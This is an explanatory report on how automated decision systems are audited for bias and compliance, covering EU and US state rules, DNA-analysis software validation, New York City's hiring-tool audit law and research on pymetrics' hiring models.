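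Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception among stand-alone uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied the official European standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to carry out assessments. Without such standards, the notified body is compulsory, according to VDE, a German testing and certification organisation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then to keep monitoring the quality system.

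The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the standards will explain how providers can comply. According to VDE, one draft, prEN 18285, would list the types of evidence needed for each requirement. This list could make audits by different firms easier to compare.

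Many stand-alone systems will remain exempt after 2 December 2027, because the requirements will not apply to those already on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly after it. The provider can even sell an unchanged system to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. An auditor of hiring software in 2028 would therefore start with the release history, to establish when the product first went on sale and how much it has changed since.

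#### Certificates and graded opinions

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to identify risks, check its own work and correct faults. An organisation can pay an outside certification body to audit it against the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a vendor could hold one and still sell a product that treats groups differently. The certificate also doesn't replace the AI Act's conformity assessment.

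The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits of how they handle the risks their services create. Auditors must analyse three types of audit risk before choosing their methods. They then give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, depending on how far the platform complies. Lam and colleagues (2024) found no other AI audit rules that specified the possible outcomes.

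These audits are also used to assess AI systems built into very large platforms, such as a system that decides which users see a job advertisement. Under the European Union's July amendment, the assessment starts with the platform's risk assessment, protective measures and audit. Regulators can still investigate the system under the AI Act.

#### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The first version would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The replacement drops both, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

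The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the remaining duties, which apply to software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and benefits. The developer must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the deployer. The deployer must notify people when they encounter the system and explain in plain language what part the system played in any unfavourable decision within 30 days of that decision. People can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The developer and deployer must both keep records for at least three years.

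An auditor could check compliance with most of these duties by reviewing a sample of files, and could check the 30-day limit by comparing two dates. But the duties don't include an audit, and a deployer could fulfil all of them without comparing how the system treats different groups. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to fix any fixable problem.

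The start date of 1 January 2027 is not certain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

California has two sets of rules. Its employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years and make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. From 1 January 2027, privacy rules approved in September 2025 will require businesses that let technology replace human judgement in significant decisions to notify people beforehand, explain the decisions on request and often let people opt out. The privacy rules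 may not cover a system that only advises a human, but Colorado's law does if the system materially influences the decision.

### How an audit can comply and miss the point

Jin and colleagues' study of DNA software, presented in April 2026, shows in detail how an audit can satisfy a standard without achieving its purpose. The software, STRmix, estimates how much more likely a DNA sample is if a particular person contributed to it than if that person didn't. Its makers say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases. A laboratory must test the software before using it, and judges may treat compliance with the ASB 018 standard as a reason to admit the software's results in court.

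The number of people whose DNA is in the sample strongly affects the software's result, and an analyst has to estimate it. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two of the five audits, from Palm Beach and Maryland, gave the software the true number, which no analyst would know in a real case. Those two audits tested the software under ideal conditions, but courts rely on the software and the analyst together.

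A laboratory can comply with ASB 018 without ever measuring how often wrong estimates lead to wrong results. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and error rates and, separately, to evaluate what analysts enter, so a laboratory can meet the two requirements with separate exercises. It also requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, but that wording doesn't commit them to any particular test.

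The laboratories didn't have to define acceptable performance in advance, either. Maryland's audit reported false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not specified the expected rates. All five audits tested accuracy only on single-person samples, the easiest kind, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under the standard.

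Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of every ambiguous requirement, so a strict assessor might have failed some of these audits. Only Maryland claimed that its audit complied with ASB 018, and three of the five audits predate the standard. The early dates matter because laboratories have little reason to improve when their existing audits already satisfy a standard. About 90 US laboratories use STRmix, but Jin and colleagues found only five reports in the public repository they searched. Two members of the team often testify as experts in cases involving such software, so they know the practice well but are not detached from the dispute.

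They recommend that standards state who must do each task, the minimum that person must do and any steps that have to come first. For estimating the number of contributors to a sample, this might produce three criteria. First, the laboratory lists the kinds of sample it intends to analyse and the highest error rate it will accept for each. Second, its own analysts estimate the number of contributors in a stated number of test samples without knowing the answers. Third, the laboratory stops using the software for any kind of sample where the error rate exceeds the limit.

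Lam and colleagues warn that more detailed requirements may lead an auditor to tick boxes that don't suit the system, but that broad requirements can be too easy to pass. The genotyping standard could have struck a reasonable compromise by letting each laboratory choose its own error limit but requiring it to do so before testing.

### Why audit the process at all?

Auditors should examine procedures as well as outcomes, because outcome statistics only describe decisions that a system has already made, and they require enough people to measure. They are little help with a rare but severe error, a group of six applicants or a system that is not yet in use. An auditor can still find out whether anyone tested for the rare error, who can switch the system off and whether a rejected applicant can reach a human.

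Some failures never appear in the results. An employer's selection rates are the same whether or not it tells applicants that software rejected them. Nor do the rates show whether a company whose system is fair this year has a plan for retesting when the provider replaces the model. Amsterdam's false positive rates could not show that the labels depended on the judgement of the city's own investigators, so someone had to ask how the city had produced the labels.

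Examining the process can also improve the statistics. Lam and colleagues imagine hiring software that splits its list of candidates into pages, with recruiters mostly contacting people on the first page. A bias auditor who counted everyone on the list as selected would find no disparity, even if one group nearly always appeared on page two. An auditor who had read the vendor's risk assessment or watched a recruiter at work would count only the people on the first page as selected.

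The best argument against process audits is that companies can write documents just to satisfy the auditor. An organisation with a large compliance department may appear more compliant than a careful small one. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing the files themselves and rerunning at least some of the tests. In the training data example, the vendor's procedure and report were in order, and the auditor found the unexamined applications only by comparing the report with the training log.

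## What has New York's mandatory bias audit produced?

New York City's audit law focuses almost entirely on outcomes. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain hiring software to have an outside auditor compare its results for people of different sexes and races, and to publish the figures. The law does not require anyone to check training logs or observe recruiters. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, so the published reports are the first evidence of how companies respond when such audits are compulsory.

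### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, twice delayed the start while it revised the detailed rules in response to public comments.

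The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to software that meets two conditions. First, a computer determined, at least in part, which information the software uses and how much weight to give it. Second, the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

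Whether software meets the second condition depends on how the employer describes its own hiring. An employer that gives a résumé-scoring program's score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and weighs the two equally apparently does not. An outsider could not tell these employers apart. Each employer makes the judgement itself and does not have to report it to the city.

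The alleged age filter at iTutorGroup would probably have escaped the law. By the EEOC's account, the company set the age limits itself rather than having software derive them, and the required statistics cover only sex and race. Groves and colleagues (2024) analysed the public comments on the draft rules and interviewed 16 people working in the new regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study, industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

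An employer that does fall under the law has four main duties:

- It must have the auditor calculate each group's selection rate, or its scoring rate if the software gives scores, and its impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, and counts the applicants whose sex or race is unknown.
- It must supply records of the software's real use if there are enough of them. The auditor may pool records from several employers, and may use test data if the real records are too few.
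- It must post a summary on the employment section of its website before using the software, and keep it there for six months after the last use. The summary includes the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each group.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

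An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. The city's penalty schedule, in the Rules of the City of New York, starts at $375. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year. They add that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting, which leaves the real cost unclear.

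Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. The department's rule includes a hypothetical audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published these results on time would have complied with the law and could keep using the software, although a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

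### Why there are so few audits

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures can't establish widespread disobedience, though they suggest it. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might never have heard of the law or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its software. It might also have an audit but have put it on an obscure page or chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

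An employer also has financial reasons not to publish its audit. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help a plaintiff's lawyer start building one. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish their figures to comply with a local law. The employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from deciding they are exempt, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this may be why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The published audits are probably not a representative sample of the hiring software in use.

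Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some New York employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. This could help applicants if the software was biased. It could also return them to human screeners, and no law requires anyone to publish those screeners' selection rates.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found more audits, though not many. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may do nothing the law covers, so the gap between the two figures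 is an upper limit on the share of these companies breaking the law, and the actual share is probably much lower.

Even published audits did not always stay available. Some employers and auditors posted their new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues saved a copy, so they had to leave it out.

### What the published audits contain

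The collection covers July 2023 to early November 2024 and contains 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. An audit here means the results for one tool and one type of job, so a single report can include several audits.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
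| No date on which the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
| No job or position named | 62% of audits |
| Test data instead of real applicants | 16% of reports |

The first row is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one that did. Ratios within an audit are not independent, and auditors often leave some out, so the 61% is only a rough guide.

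For the same reason, the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Many of the low ratios may come from small groups, and the law doesn't require a significance test. Gerchick and colleagues treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results. Of these sets, 23% included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were breakdowns by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was below four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear trend.

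An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Ratios above 1 appear when an auditor decides not to use the group with the highest rate as the comparison, for example because that group is tiny. Auditors made this decision in different ways, so impact ratios may not be comparable across reports.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary includes the reason and the group's size and rate. As a result, the audits often contained no ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants.

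#### Invented applicants and repeated results

The worst audits in the collection used test data. In some, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, so the resulting ratios are close to 1 if the groups are large, whatever the real software does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. An employer may use test data only when it has too few real records for what the rule calls a "statistically significant bias audit", but the rule doesn't define that phrase or set a standard for the test data. It requires only that the summary explain where the test data came from.

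Audits of real records have their own problem, since several employers can share one analysis. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in reports from different companies. They think the audits of HireVue's assessment software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on the same analyses. This may be legal, because an employer may use an audit of other companies' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. But an applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the audit, if any, concerned that company's applicants. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits that contained duplicate figures, though Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause of each duplicate.

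Three auditors produced more than half of the reports in the collection. Holistic AI and DCI each produced 20%, and BABL AI, the firm behind Lam and colleagues' framework for criterion audits, produced 16%. Eight other auditors produced most of the rest. A single practice at Holistic AI or DCI, such as how it picks the comparison group, can therefore affect a fifth of the reports the public sees.

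Employers must have the software audited every year they use it, but the researchers could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the software and so needed no new audit. Some of the follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before, and few identified the version of the tool, so readers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of the software, the applicants or the method of calculation.

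Some auditors announced that a tool had "passed", although the law defines no such result. One firm did so in audits that lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed in any respect. This is hard to interpret because a client might not have published a failed audit.

### How much the missing data could change

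The law requires auditors to count the applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and then lets them leave those applicants out of the ratios. Several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that a group could have had:

known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants) ≤ selection rate ≤ (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

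Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the software selected 40 of the 80 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.6. The audit reports a selection rate of 0.5 and an impact ratio of 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold. Now suppose another 40 applicants did not state their race. If they all belong to the group, its true rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, if the software rejected them all, and as high as 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, if it selected them all. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11. At the upper end, the group would have been the most selected, and the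 auditor should have measured the others against it.

In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had an unknown demographic group, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. This share is not an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues call the limits illustrative and accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, as the limits assume. When they assumed instead that these applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

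Auditors could narrow the range by publishing selection rates for applicants whose race is unknown too, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. They usually know whether the software selected each of these applicants. The table shows the effect in the example if the software had selected 20 of the 40 unknown applicants. The last row assumes instead that the group makes up a fifth of both the known and the unknown applicants.

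| What the auditor assumes about the 40 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group, and the software could have selected any number of them | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Any number could belong to the group, and the software selected 20 of the 40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Eight belong to the group, and the software could have selected any number of the eight | 0.76 | 0.91 |

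The lowest possible ratio is below 0.8 in every row, so readers could not conclude from the published 0.83 that the tool met the four-fifths rule. With four unknown applicants instead of 40, the lowest ratio would be 0.79 even under the harshest assumption. Readers can do this calculation for any audit that gives the number of unknown applicants, and have reason to be wary of one that doesn't.

### How the city enforced the law

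The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But a candidate who never received a notice may not know that the employer used software, and one who suspects it can't tell whether the law covers that software.

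In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that it was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the job. She described its approach as "education-first".

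The New York State Comptroller was harsher. Its audit of 2 December 2025 judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received only two complaints about these tools, Hoodline (2026) reported. But when the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

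The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. According to the law firm, the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the experts at the city's technology office.

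All 32 companies had already published an audit, which put them among the city's most visibly compliant employers. The review therefore could not identify employers that used covered software and published nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought the department had no legal power to look for such employers without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it could investigate on its own initiative and rarely did.

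The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found. These promises should improve checks on companies that publish audits, but they do little about companies that publish none.

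Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in an autumn speech on AI.

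The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office that recommends enforcement and runs its own online complaint portal, Hoodline reported in May 2026. A portal would fix the misrouted calls, but applicants would still need to know that software had assessed them.

### In defence of the law

New York had no earlier law of this kind to copy. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) described the city's law as the first in the country and as an example of how cities and states act when Congress has passed no comprehensive law. The council had to specify an audit before the profession had agreed on what one was, and it gave the task to an agency that mostly deals with shops and employers. A modest first version with simple statistics was reasonable, since few employers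 could have calculated error rates.

Before July 2023, employers did not have to test the hiring software they bought or disclose any results. The law required them to post their audits on public websites, so its critics can now point to random test data, ratios above 1 and missing applicants. The city also relied on this public record when it checked on employers. It took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where two members of Gerchick's team work.

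The record cannot show whether hiring has become fairer. Few comparable figures exist from before the law, employers chose whether to be in the sample, and many reports omit details needed to compare one year with the next. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or only making it harder to monitor.

Several remedies that Gerchick and colleagues propose would cost little. The city could keep every audit in one public archive, require a standard format that includes the tool's version number, and bar employers from using a covered tool until they have registered a compliant audit. Registration alone would still let employers decide for themselves that they were exempt. The city could mostly fix this by asking every employer that scores or ranks applicants with software to file a one-page statement of whether the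 law applies and why. An inspector could then check the stated reasons against how the employer hires.

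## Can a system pass its audit and still discriminate?

Most of the bias audits published in New York name no job or position, and the city lets auditors pool the records of several employers. Software can look fair in pooled figures and still put one group at a disadvantage in particular jobs. The best evidence of this comes from pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, because outside researchers have studied it twice. In 2020 it paid university researchers to audit how it built its models. It later gave Bommasani and colleagues four years of recommendations to analyse, and it could not veto what they published. pymetrics passed the audit, but its recommendations for many individual jobs would have failed the same test.

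### What the 2020 audit checked

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how pymetrics builds a model in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. An employer chooses 50 to 100 of its best staff in a given job, and they play pymetrics's games. The software learns how their play differs from that of other people in the pymetrics database and looks for applicants who play like the chosen staff. Before release, pymetrics tests the model on a reference group, usually more than 10,000 earlier players who stated their sex and race. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8, pymetrics is not supposed to release the model.

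The auditors, four computer scientists at Northeastern University, checked whether the company really did this. They had access to the code, internal manuals and the records of seven completed models, and spent most of their time on the one that came with its data. Their main findings were favourable:

- The code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial groups.
- The models did not use sex or race as inputs.
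- When the auditors manipulated the data about an employer's staff, they could not get a biased model past the test.
- A data scientist could technically upload an untested model, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer made this unlikely.

The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the limits they listed, some of which were substantial. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not test whether the company's games predict job performance or check its annual retests of models already in use.

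The auditors could not confirm that the reference group resembled the people who would apply for each job. This worried them less partly because pymetrics said that it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. They had not audited this safeguard.

pymetrics also supplied the sample, including five models that it said it had picked at random from recent work. Wilson and colleagues assumed good faith and saw no reason to doubt it. In general, though, a company that picks the audited sample can hide bias, so auditors should draw the sample themselves from a complete list of the systems in use.

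### Fair on average, unfair in particular jobs

pymetrics' own figures were reassuring too. Its researchers examined 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with white ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men. But the ratios for Black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

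Bommasani and colleagues had far more data, covering about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. They calculated results for all positions together and for each position separately.

| Group | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
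|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

Every pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but 82 of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of those positions. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact, and 19% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one of them.

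These figures are corrected for multiple testing. Before the correction, 8.5% of positions showed adverse impact on Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may still matter to a regulator, which can choose to investigate particular employers.

The gaps in the affected positions were large. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants there as often as the most recommended group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, it would have recommended another 29,320 of 115,317 applications, which implies a gap of about 25 points.

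The affected positions also tended to attract many applicants, partly because a significance test may have missed similar gaps in positions with fewer applicants.

When Bommasani and colleagues looked at sex alone, only 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact on women. When they combined sex and race, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to do, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. These percentages are higher partly because comparing more groups tends to raise the top selection rate, against which the researchers measure every other group.

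### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 for group B |
| Finance job | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 for group A |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and a z of 4.4 in each makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out, so an auditor who had only the pooled figures would find no disparity. A group A applicant rejected for the finance job gains nothing from the software favoring group A for the warehouse job.

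Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, uses a similar example in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* and calls it "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures suggest that dilution was more common than reversal, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. To illustrate dilution, suppose a quarter of a group's applications go to jobs where 30% of the group and 60% of everyone else are selected, and the rest go to jobs where 60% of all applicants are selected. The group's pooled selection rate is 52.5%, and its impact ratio is 0.88. The ratio in the first set of jobs is still 0.50, but most of the group's applications go to the second set, which raises the pooled figure.

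Grouping jobs by broad occupation still hid adverse impact in some positions. For Black applicants, the average ratio was 0.87 in management and 0.83 in business and finance, although both categories contained positions with adverse impact. Only the architecture and engineering category had an average below 0.8.

### When pooling is justified

A vendor could reply, correctly for many jobs, that only pooled data is large enough to test. Fewer than half of the pymetrics positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. If a job has 100 white and 20 Black applicants, and the software recommends 60 of the white applicants and 9 of the Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.2, so the auditor can't rule out chance. If ten such jobs had the same results, pooling them would raise z to 3.9.

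Pooling is therefore reasonable for jobs with few applicants that involve similar work and use the same model and cut-off. It is much harder to defend for jobs with many applicants, or for a vendor's entire business. The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received an average of almost 500 applications each from Black applicants, which is plenty for a separate test. An auditor could test the large jobs individually, pool the small ones in sensible groups, and publish both the average ratio and how much the ratios vary.

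The law also applies to individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues call analyzing only pooled data an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidelines, which regulators wrote to find out whether a single employer discriminates. By contrast, the worked example in New York's rules appears to merge a vendor's records from several employers. An employer there could publish a reassuring ratio without knowing the ratio for its own jobs.

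### What the job-by-job results leave open

The 2020 audit and the later study can both be right, because the audit found that pymetrics tested its models properly on a reference group, while the study measured what happened to real applicants. A model could pass on the reference group but fail on real applicants if, for example, the Black applicants for a consulting job played the games differently from the Black players in the database. The study does not establish whether this happened, or whether pymetrics' retests caught any of the failing models.

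Bana told Smith that she had no causal evidence, but guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people inflate balloons, and someone close to poverty may take fewer risks than someone who has always been financially comfortable. The models also learn from an employer's current staff, who may not be diverse.

Race was missing for most applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this makes their totals too low, because they could not count those applicants and some positions had too few recorded applicants to test. The missing data could also make the ratio for a particular position too high or too low. pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey of sex and race. The share was lower in the later data, possibly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask.

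The study also did not test whether the games select people who do the job well. Without that evidence, or a less discriminatory alternative for comparison, nobody can tell from the impact ratios whether an employer broke the law. US law may not have applied to many of the positions. Of the applicants whose country is known, only about 35% were in the United States, and the most common city was London.

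Some accounts of the study go further than its evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the researchers, says that the tools "increase racial bias". To show an increase, the researchers needed to know how the same employers would have treated the same applicants without pymetrics. They had no such comparison, and the employers might otherwise have used a biased recruiter or a worse test.

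### Rejection by every employer

A bias audit of one employer also doesn't cover what happens when its applicants apply elsewhere. For example, pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for new applications, so one poor performance could hurt a person's chances with other employers throughout that period.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used. Someone who applied to two companies with the same model would get the same score from both. Few people did so, but different models can also agree when they give similar weight to the same game results.

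The researchers measured systemic rejection, which is when the software recommends a person for none of the positions they apply to. Some of this would happen by bad luck. If four employers reached unrelated decisions, the chance of rejection by all of them would be the product of their rejection rates:

P(rejected by all four) = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and 0.418⁴ is about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact version of this independence baseline, with the actual rejection rate of each position. The observed rate was higher than the baseline however many positions people applied to. Among those who applied to four, 10% received no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%, but only 522 people did so, which makes that about 21 people.

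For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of rejection by every company was close to what would be expected if the companies had made their decisions independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from the shared vendor.

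The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Employers that shared no software would still often reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding. The excess therefore shows that the rejections were related, but not how much of that was due to using one vendor.

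In a more encouraging simulation, pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was rejected by every model. But people apply for only some jobs. When the researchers limited applicants to models that overlapped with their actual applications, an applicant had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

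An audit of one employer can't detect this. Imagine two employers that each reject 40% of every group. If their decisions are unrelated, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both, but if they use the same model, 40% will be. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios are the same in either case. Only someone who can link a person's results across employers, usually the vendor, would notice the difference. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to get records of these results.

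Systemic rejection doesn't necessarily count as discrimination legally, because the people affected may share no protected characteristic. It can still keep someone out of work for reasons no employer has checked.

### The recruiter who sees the recommendation

pymetrics gives recommendations, and employers decide whom to interview. Bommasani and colleagues think that applicants without a recommendation had little chance, since the average position attracted about 2,400 applications, but they had no data on the final decisions.

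An auditor who examines only the software can miss a gap that builds up over two stages of hiring. If the software's impact ratio for a group is 0.85 and the recruiter's is 0.90, each stage passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, which fails. Even a fair recruiter wouldn't correct the software's share of the gap, because applicants rejected by the software would never reach the recruiter.

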